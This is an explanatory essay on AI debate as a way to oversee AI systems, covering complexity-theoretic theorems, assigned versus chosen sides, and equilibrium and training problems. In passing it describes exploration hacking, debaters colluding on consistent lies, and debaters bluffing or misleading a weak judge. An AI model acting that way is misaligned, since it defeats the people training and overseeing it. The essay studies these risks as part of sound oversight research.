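# Which side the debater defends in complexity-theoretic models of debate

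## Debate games and what it means to defend a side

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a human, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to train them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the game its standard form. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither can benefit from letting its opponent's mistakes pass.

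A debate game is meant to help a judge who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and so cannot reward the good one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the prospect of AI systems that match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, where human feedback is no longer a reliable guide to what the system did. An opponent with a stake in finding faults can give the judge the missing information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as adversarial information that the judge would not get by looking at the answer alone.

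*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large code change and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, a call to an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live software runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up that one small fact, without understanding the rest of the code.

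Whether debate works with human judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Theorists instead replace the human judge with an efficient algorithm, restrict the questions to those with a yes-or-no answer, and try to prove that the right side wins. They often call the debaters "provers" and the judge the "verifier".

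### Yes-or-no questions and what a judge can settle

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. Complexity theorists represent the problem by the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and call that set a language, L. They write L(x) = 1 when the answer on input x is yes and L(x) = 0 when it is no. They sort problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, which for a number is its number of digits.

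The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is checking whether any two appointments in a diary overlap, which an algorithm can do by sorting them by starting time and comparing neighbours. A polynomial-time judge can do this without a debate.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that lets the judge check the claim efficiently. One example is whether a hundred wedding guests can sit at ten tables so that no two enemies share one. Finding a seating plan may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished plan against the list of feuds. A single debater is enough here, since it only has to hand over the plan. Someone defending "yes" can produce a plan, but as far as anyone knows, there is no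 comparably short evidence for "no" that works for every guest list. This inequality between the sides recurs in almost every debate protocol.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go with a limit on the number of turns, where the problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win from a given position. The answer depends on a huge tree of moves and replies, so one recorded game is not a witness, because the loser might have played better. But if two perfect players play a single game, a novice can settle the question by counting the score. The same idea underlies the 2018 theorem that debate between players with unlimited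 computing power can decide every problem in PSPACE.

Nobody can write human judgement down as an algorithm, so the models represent it as an oracle, a black box that answers any query in one step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a review of the research on caffeine and learning. The written plan for the review is the algorithm, and "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" is a query to the oracle. Both the debaters and the judge may query the oracle. A trained model answers the debaters' queries by predicting what a person would say, but a person has to answer the judge's. The number of queries the judge makes therefore measures human labour, and the goal of the theorems is to keep it small.

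Black-box queries also explain why there are two debaters. In an interactive proof, one untrusted prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the truth about any PSPACE problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this result fails once the computation includes black-box queries. They recover efficient checking by making two provers compete.

### Completeness and soundness

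A typical theorem about debate guarantees completeness, meaning that a true claim wins if properly defended, and soundness, meaning that a false claim loses if properly opposed. In an interactive proof with a single prover, the verifier has to detect false claims unaided. In a debate, the verifier relies mostly on the opponent to expose false claims, so soundness doesn't guarantee that a false claim loses if the opponent fails to challenge it.

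In the definition from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debater A argues that the input belongs to the language and debater B argues that it does not. If the input is in the language, A's prescribed strategy must make the judge accept with probability at least c, whatever B does and however much computing power B has. If it is not, B's prescribed strategy must keep that probability at or below s, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Without randomness, c is 1 and s is 0, so the side defending the right answer always wins. For a protocol with an unpredictable oracle, the paper proves the result with c equal to 3/5 and s equal to 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can widen this gap.

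An honest strategy is the strategy the protocol prescribes for the debater whose side is true. So a protocol of this kind has two honest strategies, one for when the answer is yes and one for when it is no.

### Three meanings of "honest debater"

The literature uses "honest" freely, and it is easy to read more into the word than the proofs contain. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of one usage. In its model, Prover 0 always tries to convince the judge that the answer is 0, and Prover 1 always tries to convince the judge that it is 1. "The honest prover" is the one whose assigned answer is correct for the given input, so the label can switch from one prover to the other when the input changes, even if both systems stay the same.

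An honest debater can also be one that chose the true side. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the first debater, Alice, opens by announcing an answer, and her honest strategy begins with announcing the correct one. This is closer to the everyday sense of "honest", because if Alice announces the wrong answer, she could have announced the right one.

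The everyday sense of "honest" is a third one, a disposition to tell the truth in and out of the game, whether or not an opponent is there to object. Someone deploying the system would want this disposition, but the theorems do not guarantee it. They concern only the debater whose assigned side is true and the debater who chose the true side. A system that argues a false side because the rules assigned it may be truthful in all its other work, as a defence lawyer may be. When sides are assigned, even a system with no regard for truth counts as honest whenever its side is true.

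The three can be connected, but each link is an extra premise. If the true side can win against every opponent, then a debater that is free to choose, aims to win and can tell which side is true has a reason to choose the true one. Irving and colleagues rely on roughly this reasoning when they expect training toward optimal play to produce honesty. Showing that the trained system has a disposition to be honest takes further argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI research agent trained by debate would be safe to use. They begin with a protocol that has an honest equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy alone. They then have to argue separately that training came close to that equilibrium, that the system does not become much less honest in use, and that its surroundings can tolerate the remaining errors. One obstacle is exploration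 hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. In 2025 they had ideas for ruling it out but acknowledged that they did not yet know how.

### One question under three conventions

A debater can get a side in three ways, depending on the protocol. These differ in who picks the side, where the judge reads off the answer, and what an honest player must be able to do.

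| Convention | Who picks the side | Where the judge reads off the answer | What honest play requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | The rules, before the debaters see the question | The seat of the winner | A winning line of play from whichever seat the truth favours |
| Chosen answers | Both debaters, or only the first, after seeing the question | The answer the winner stated, or the rejection of the only answer on offer | Working out the true answer and then defending it; where only one debater answers, the other must be able to expose a false answer |
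| A chosen answer met by a probability | The first debater; the second takes no side | The first debater's answer, with its payoffs as evidence of how far to trust such answers | From the first debater, correct and robust supporting claims; from the second, probabilities whose errors the first cannot exploit |

"Is this number prime?" shows the differences, if the judge is so weak that it can do only one division. (Any computer can test a number for primality without a debate, so the weakness is artificial.)

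Under assigned roles, one debater always argues "prime" and the other always argues "composite". Suppose the rules let the "composite" debater name one number, other than 1 and the number in question, for the judge to divide by. Given 91, it names 7 and wins because the division leaves no remainder. Given 97, every number it could name leaves a remainder, so "prime" wins without saying anything. Neither debater states an answer, because its role already determines which one it defends. The 2023 and 2026 models just described both work this way.

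The "composite" debater must find a factor, while the "prime" debater has nothing to do. Finding a factor is easy for 91. For a number hundreds of digits long, a quick test can show that a factor exists without revealing one, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. The debater defending "composite" can therefore be right and still be unable to win. When the number is 91, the debater defending "prime" has no true case to make and can win only if its opponent overlooks both 7 and 13.

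When debaters choose their own answers, neither has to defend the false one. In the 2018 question-answering game, both debaters can look at 91 before answering, and both may say "composite", in which case the answer is the same whoever wins. If one says "prime", the other can refute it by showing that 7 is a factor. Choosing an answer requires a debater to know or guess which one is true before it speaks, whereas a debater assigned a side could search for factors without forming a view about whether the number has any.

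In some protocols, only one debater chooses a side. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice would announce "prime" or "composite" and break her case into subclaims, each with its own answer. The second debater, Bob, announces no answer. He can object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, or he can pick a subclaim for the next round. The rounds continue until they reach a claim that the judge checks directly. For Bob, honesty means carrying out the prescribed checks, so it is a little strained to say that he defends a side. He can do this without knowing which of Alice's subclaims is wrong, as long as he knows how to sample them with a fair chance of picking a wrong one.

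The remaining convention goes further in that direction. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the first debater chooses an answer and the second replies with a probability. Say the first debater, the prover, answers "composite" and offers as subclaims that 2 divides 91, that 3 divides 91, and so on up to 9. The second debater, the estimator, attaches a probability to each and puts 0.2 on the subclaim about 7. The prover picks out that subclaim and declares the probability too low. The judge divides, finds the subclaim true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 while the estimator loses as much. Had the prover declared the probability too high, it would have lost 0.8 instead. (The full protocol adds smaller payments in earlier rounds.)

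An estimator that had assigned 0.99 to the same subclaim would have left the prover almost nothing to win. The estimator must produce probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can do so using not much more computation than the prover. It may do this without determining whether the number is prime.

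## Fixed yes and no roles in the PSPACE theorem

In the best-known theorem about debate, each debater has an assigned side. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which each debater may state any answer, but their proof is for a game in which Alice always argues yes and Bob always argues no. They show that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The number of turns grows only polynomially with the length of the question.

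### From a single witness to a long debate

The judge is an efficient algorithm, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. With no debaters, H can solve exactly the problems in P. If Alice may first make one statement x, she can win exactly when some x makes H output 1. Logicians write this as ∃x. H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is". This is the definition of NP, with x as the witness.

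Now let Bob reply with a statement y, chosen to make H output 0. Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply, so she can win exactly when

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∀ means "for all". Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, use an example about logic circuits, which fits here if one turns their question round: given a circuit, is there a smaller one that does the same job? Alice names a smaller circuit. Bob, if he can, names an input on which the two circuits disagree. The judge counts the gates and runs both circuits on that one input. Without Bob, the judge would be stuck, because a circuit with a hundred binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and Alice's circuit might go wrong on only one of them.

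Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. Debates with a fixed number of turns decide the problems on one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes with P at the bottom and NP on the first rung. If the number of turns n may itself grow polynomially with the length of q, the debates reach PSPACE. For every language L in that class there is a judge H such that

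q is in L exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁. H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Irving and colleagues match complexity classes to ways of training AI systems. P corresponds to supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, and NP to reinforcement learning, where they only have to recognise a good answer. Debate corresponds to the classes above NP.

### An older theorem about alternation

The 2018 proof is two sentences long and takes its main step from a textbook. The underlying result comes from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. It accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch only if all of them do. They proved that the problems this machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory.

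Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, retells the result as a game in which two players take turns writing bits, and a fixed polynomial-time judge then reads them and picks the winner. The 2018 theorem uses the same game, and Li and colleagues also trace the idea to the 1981 paper. Irving and colleagues contributed the interpretation, in which H stands for a human supervisor and the players stand for trained AI systems.

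The hard part of the proof is showing that a short debate can check a very long computation. A program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, far more than a judge could retrace. Suppose Alice claims that a program gets from its starting state to "accept" in 1,024 steps. She states the full contents of its memory at step 512. Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes, Alice states the contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it against the program. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take a hundred rounds.

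If Alice's first claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false whatever midpoint she names, so Bob can always pick a false half. If her claim is true, she can name the real midpoint every time, and Bob never has a false half to pick.

Showing that such debates cannot go beyond PSPACE is easier. An algorithm can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, and it needs little memory because it only has to store the current line.

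### The honest player changes with the question

The quantifiers fix which side each player defends. Alice makes the "there is" moves, and nothing she writes counts as conceding that the answer is no. *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs* (Goldberg, 2022) gives students a small example called the "formula game", in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Alice wants the finished formula to be true, and Bob wants it to be false.

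Suppose Alice sets x and then Bob sets y. If the formula is "x or y", Alice wins by setting x to true. If it is "exactly one of x and y is true", Bob wins by giving y the same value as x. Alice is the honest player in the first game, and Bob is in the second.

On every question, exactly one of the two debaters, Alice or Bob, can force a win. If Alice has no opening statement that survives every reply, Bob has a winning reply to each of her openings, and the same reasoning applies to any number of turns. The player who can force a win is always the one defending the true side, so completeness and soundness both hold with certainty.

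The judge therefore learns the answer from who wins, and only if the player with the true side plays well enough to win. The rules always give one player the false side. Against perfect opposition, that player loses whatever move it makes, so optimal play doesn't limit what it says. It may bluff, make false claims or give up, and the theorem still holds.

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting the primes below some limit. The judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime but cannot test exponentially many numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many in its lower half, and the judge gets her count for the upper half by subtraction. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

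The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The table shows the debate, with the true count in brackets after each count she claims. The notation [8, 16) means the numbers from 8 up to but not including 16.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 16) | 7 (6) | [0, 8): 4 (4) | [8, 16): 3 (2) | [8, 16) |
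| [8, 16) | 3 (2) | [8, 12): 1 (1) | [12, 16): 2 (1) | [12, 16) |
| [12, 16) | 2 (1) | [12, 14): 1 (1) | [14, 16): 1 (0) | [14, 16) |
| [14, 16) | 1 (0) | 14: 0 (0) | 15: 1 (0) | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 3 divides it, and Bob wins.

Alice could instead have claimed five primes below 8 and two above, and Bob would then have challenged [0, 8). Two correct counts cannot add up to a wrong total, so however Alice splits a false count, at least one of the two parts is false. Bob has to challenge a false part, though. If he had challenged [0, 8) in the debate above, where Alice's count of four was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total.

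If Alice says six and splits it truthfully, Bob cannot win. If he takes the same path as before, her counts are now two for [8, 16), one for [12, 16), none for [14, 16) and none for 15, and the judge confirms that 15 is not prime. Any other path also ends at a number about which she has told the truth. She must stay accurate at every split, because if she said six and then claimed there were three primes in each half, Bob could beat her even though her opening answer was right.

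This example does not have fixed yes and no roles. Alice chooses her number after seeing the question, and Bob can only object to it, so if she correctly says six, he has to defend the false side. To match the game in the theorem, the question would have to include the number, as in "Are there exactly seven primes below 16?" Alice would then have to argue for yes, and she would lose to a competent Bob.

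Letting Alice choose which answer to defend also changes what the judge learns when she loses. In a yes-or-no debate, if Alice loses, the answer is no. If she claims that the answer is seven and loses, the judge learns only that seven is wrong. The judge gets the right number only if Alice gives it, and she has reason to, because only the right number wins against optimal play.

### What the theorem assumes

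With sixteen numbers, anyone could play Bob's part by hand. For all numbers of up to n binary digits, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 took roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about 10¹⁵ steps when n is 100, and far more than any computer could perform when n is 1,000, although the debate would last only a thousand rounds. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues stress that Bob must determine which of Alice's subclaims is false, which may be far harder than producing them. Debaters with limited computing power need different protocols.

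The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error and that the theorist can choose H to suit the problem, whereas no one can choose a real judge's abilities and biases this way. Irving and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that, above some level of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people are above that level.

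The halving method can check a long simulation, such as a model of a physical system, if each state determines the next. But if every step includes some randomness, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob with no faulty step to point to. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are written into the question beforehand, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

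They call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect workable machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude only that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not be what limits debate, because the limit could instead be the models' capacity and how well people can train them.

### How much the judge has to read

A person may be unable to follow a debate of a thousand rounds even if every step is easy to check. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly. The problems for which this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed advice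 string of polynomial length for each input length. This class includes all of PSPACE, so a judge can decide any problem covered by the 2018 theorem by reading very little.

In this model, Prover 0 and Prover 1 have fixed roles. When the paper calls them Alice and Bob, Alice is Prover 0, so she argues for "no", the opposite of her role in 2018.

The main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out the entire calculation that the judge would otherwise do, one logic gate at a time, and Bob points to a single gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he points to the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there.

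In the calculation "(a and b) or c" with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the correct result is 1, but Alice's role obliges her to argue for 0. If she gives 0 for "a and b", Bob points to that gate, and the judge sees that both inputs are 1. If she gives 1 for "a and b" but 0 for the final result, Bob points to the final gate, whose inputs are 1 and 0. If she writes everything correctly, the final result is 1 and she has conceded. If b is 0 instead, the correct result is 0, so Alice can fill in every gate truthfully and Bob has no error to point to.

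Identifying one of m gates takes about log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total, or about 23 for a calculation with a million gates. For a PSPACE problem, the players first hold an ordinary debate and then cross-examine the judge's calculation of who won.

Logarithmic growth is also the best possible for any problem whose answer depends on every input bit. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different bit positions over all possible debates. If all n input bits matter, k must be at least log₂ n. Proving a slightly higher minimum, log₂ n + 6, for some problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. That would be a breakthrough, since the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n.

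Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a judge could handle a million-bit input with around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is the theoretical minimum, and their general guarantee is weaker. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, their formula gives about 63 queries, which is still far fewer than a million.

An earlier result of the same type also uses fixed sides. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had player 1 claim that the input is in the language and player 0 claim that it is not. They proved that a judge who tosses a logarithmic number of coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This does not contradict the log₂ n minimum, because their constant covers only the debate, whereas the 2026 count includes the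 input.

The 2026 paper still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and cross-examination works only if Alice can write the judge's reasoning as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading so little would be enough for the judge if the debaters were weaker, or if the judge were something like a large language model, whose workings the debaters cannot exploit.

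## Debaters who choose their own answers

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for fixed roles, but in the game they propose for training AI systems, the debaters choose their own answers. The judge picks a winner by following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the judge can compare any two destinations, perfect play needs only two statements to find the best one. If Alice names anything less than the best, Bob can name something better and win, so she has to start with the best.

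Because the debaters state their answers before they argue, the argument matters only in training, and afterwards a user can take the stated answer without running the debate. With fixed roles, the user still has to run the debate, because the answer depends on who wins.

Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues contrast their game with legal argument and competitive debating. Since both debaters may defend the true answer, neither has to fool the judge. They give two reasons for wanting this. The first is that nobody knows in advance what fooling the judge would consist of, and the second is that the training does not explicitly teach deception. The first reason matters most for open-ended questions. Telling a debater to defend a wrong answer to a question about vacations requires someone who knows which answers are wrong, and debate is meant for questions where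 the designers don't know. The designers can assign "yes" and "no" without knowing which is true, but only for yes-or-no questions.

The hope is that in equilibrium both debaters try as hard as they can to tell the truth convincingly, by raising subtle points rather than by salesmanship. The judge can help by punishing a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. Nobody has a definition of honesty to score debaters by, so a rule meant to reward both whenever both are honest could let them collude on lies that fit together.

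### From an assigned side to a chosen one

Irving and colleagues do not prove that free choice leads to true answers. For yes-or-no questions, their theorem provides most of a proof, and the following derivation, which is not in their paper, completes it.

Suppose at first that only Alice chooses her answer. She reads the question and says "yes" or "no". If she says "yes", she plays the role that argues for yes in the theorem's game, and Bob plays the other. If she says "no", they swap roles. The role arguing for the true answer can always force a win, so a false answer would give Bob the winning role. With unlimited computing power, Alice therefore gives the true answer and wins, whatever the question.

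The judge now learns the answer from what Alice says. The judge learns nothing from who wins, because Alice always wins under optimal play. Bob always gets the false side, which is the situation Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. Alice tells the truth because Bob would beat her if she didn't, so her answers are only as reliable as his ability to beat a false one.

In a variant of this game, Alice and Bob answer at the same time. If their answers differ, each plays the role that matches their own answer. If they agree, there is no debate and the game is a draw. When the true answer is yes, Alice gets the following score, and Bob gets its negative.

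| | Bob says "yes" | Bob says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "yes" | 0 | +1 |
| Alice says "no" | −1 | 0 |

Alice scores one point more by saying "yes" than by saying "no", whatever Bob says, and the same is true of Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to give the true answer, "yes", and draw, so neither defends the false answer. If both said "no", the judge would hear a false answer and no argument against it. But either player could gain a point by switching to "yes", so players who want to win would not both say "no".

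The derivation depends on the theorem's assumptions about the debaters and the judge. Free choice gives a debater a reason to pick whichever side will win, even if that side is a persuasive falsehood.

### When both debaters give the same answer

The draw in the table is a convenient assumption that causes trouble in training. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski (2020) objects that there is no training signal when both debaters give the same answer. They may also agree long before their answers are any good, because both are usually the same neural network. Irving and colleagues worried about a related cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying.

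In the replies to Demski, Vanessa Kosoy proposed that the judge flip a coin when the answers match. Alternatively, the judge could state a probability for each answer, p₁ and p₂, and give the first debater a reward of p₁ − p₂ and the second a reward of p₂ − p₁. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the first debater gains 0.3 and the second loses 0.3. Matching answers earn zero, but Kosoy saw no reason for a learning algorithm to stop at zero while it might still find something that earns more. She granted that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers.

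Demski had understood the game differently, with ties going to the first player. Once Alice has given the best answer, Bob gains nothing by repeating it, so his best option is a plausible lie. The debaters then always disagree, but one of them again has to lie, and the judge can guess which. Demski feared that a judge who expects the first speaker to be right will stop checking. In his mock debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, the first AI answers 92 and refuses to give any evidence, since evidence could only expose it to attack. The second AI loses even though it offers a breakdown that the judge could check.

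Rohin Shah suggested throwing out debates in which the answers match and sampling new answers or a new question. Demski replied that the debaters would get no feedback on the questions where they agree if trainers changed the question, and that trainers might have to sample very many answers if they kept it. Shah added that trainers could reward variety early on and phase the reward out, and Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work. Vojtěch Kovařík preferred to let the second debater repeat the first one's answer, which would make the debate a draw. He thought this would give a poor training signal but possibly a better equilibrium.

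Kosoy had always pictured debate with one agent arguing for yes and the other for no. Demski said this would greatly reduce his worries about the judge, but that one could then no longer speak of a truth-telling equilibrium. The remaining question is whether debate usually exposes false claims, given enough time. Assigning sides ensures an argument on every question, but neither debater is ever asked what it thinks the answer is.

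Even when debaters are equally matched, speaking first or second can be an advantage. Irving and colleagues propose three remedies. The debaters could make each pair of statements at the same time, which may be noisier or harder to learn. They could debate every question twice with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read. Or the judge could give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go. A handicap requires a verdict that is a graded score or is noisy enough to act as one. These remedies address speaking order, but not what Bob should do when Alice already has the right answer.

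### Switching, conceding and admitting ignorance

In the derivation, a debater argues for one answer to the end, and in the 2018 game a debater who switches answers loses. If Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali, she cannot then switch to Hawaii. Even if Hawaii is the best place, she should have opened with it, and Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend it because they care about the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. The rule also keeps debates short, since the judge follows a single line of argument. In their image-recognition experiment, liars did better when they could change their story midway.

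Under this rule, a debater who realizes halfway through that its answer was an honest mistake gains nothing by admitting it. Irving and colleagues consider a variant that uses a new pair of agents at every step and scores each pair separately, so the seventh Alice has no motive to defend a misstatement by the second. The judge then has to assess single statements in the middle of a debate. This may be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

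A debater can also resign when it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence doesn't end the debate, because the judge may have overlooked something. For example, a judge who feels sure about vacationing in Bali may have forgotten about needing a passport.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes human debates run at OpenAI in 2019. Its rules let debaters concede a point without conceding the debate. Each debater raises objections to parts of the other's argument. The other either accepts an objection, which then becomes part of its own argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate. If nobody challenges anything, the judge decides on the arguments as they stand, assuming that each conceded objection would more likely than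 not have held up. The debaters did not choose their answers, because one always defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. In the 2020 discussion, Christiano described a revision in which the debaters return to the original dispute after settling the smaller one. Either may then concede, but a debater who has made an untenable claim is still penalized for it.

A debater who chooses its own answer can say that the question is too hard to settle, which a debater assigned "yes" or "no" cannot do. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully justifies it. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. When Bob names an advantage of Bali, she has to respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it. Bob beats her if he names one she cannot offset this way.

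The test is clearer in a board game. Suppose the question is who wins with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice answers that the game will go on too long to tell, and she has to defend that answer like any other. The two then play, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has justified her answer.

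The difficulty is setting the standard of proof. If "nobody can know" always wins, debate is useless, but the designers will notice. They may not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but doesn't, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

### When the answer that wins is false

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model in which debaters choose their own answers. Both debaters see the true state of the world and pick answers simultaneously. They then take turns arguing, the judge makes one check on the world and scores them, and the higher scorer's answer becomes the verdict. Debaters who argue perfectly can work out in advance how any pair of answers would fare, so choosing an answer is like choosing a row in the table above, except that there is a row and a column for every possible answer. Kovařík and Carey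 call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends in a true verdict.

To find out when this happens, they study a simple case called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on them. Each debater may reveal N features and cannot lie about them. The judge starts with accurate background odds, updates on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate b. If the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores

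|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

so it gains by being closer to the judge's final estimate than its opponent is. Identical answers score zero.

Kovařík and Carey prove that, when chance decides who argues first, the optimal answers are exactly those in a certain range of estimates. The bottom of the range is the judge's final estimate if the debater pushing the estimate down argues second, and the top is the judge's final estimate if the debater pushing it up argues second. This definition does not refer to the truth, so the truth can lie outside the range. In that case both debaters give a false answer, although both can see the true one.

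When the quantity depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The range then narrows to the true value, so the debate is truth-promoting. With N + 1 features, it may not be. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of three coins show heads. Each debater may reveal two coins, and there are plenty of irrelevant coins to reveal instead. The probability stays at one half until the judge has seen all three relevant coins. Neither debater can reveal all three alone, and either can refuse to reveal the last one. Both therefore answer "one half", even though they know the right answer is 0 or 1.

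The error can be larger when one side needs more evidence than the other. For example, the question might be whether N + 1 dials, each of which can point anywhere from 0 to 1, all point to exactly 1. The judge considers this next to impossible and will believe it only after seeing every dial, so a debater who says "no" can win by revealing other things. If the dials all point to 1, both debaters say "no", and the error is as large as it can be. A dishonest debater may also stall by revealing an apparent problem that the opponent must spend a turn explaining away.

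Debate is more accurate on some kinds of question. If the features are independent pieces of evidence, each shifts the judge's belief by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. The order of speaking then doesn't matter, and the only optimal answer is the one supported by each side's N strongest points. Its error is the net effect of the points they had no time to make. In another version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how far the answer can vary between worlds. For N = 25, that is L/32.

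Kovařík and Carey also show that if swapping the order of argument greatly changes the debaters' scores, the range is wide and the debate is probably far from the truth. It is therefore useful to measure first-mover advantage before applying remedies to remove it.

These failures arise because the debaters can only reveal facts. Kovařík and Carey expect that broader claims, which commit a debater and can later prove false, will be critical to making debate work. The three-coin question shows why. If Alice can say whether each half of a row of coins has an odd number of heads, and Bob can pick which half to examine next, they soon reach a single coin that the judge can look at. As in the debate about primes, if Alice's answer for the whole row is false, her claim about one of the halves must be false too.

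### Should a losing debater fight on?

A debater that has picked the wrong answer may still try to win with it. Irving and colleagues compare it to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of a lucky win. Misleading the judge could work the same way. They suggest graded scores between −1 and 1, so that a move that worsens the average outcome is penalized.

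Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, wanted to change more than that. He assumes that every bad argument has a sound rebuttal, but that the judge may also accept unsound ones. If the debaters never run out of unsound rebuttals, whoever speaks last wins. Under zero-sum scoring at the end of the debate, a debater with no honest arguments left would then rather keep attacking, with a roughly even chance of winning, than accept a certain loss.

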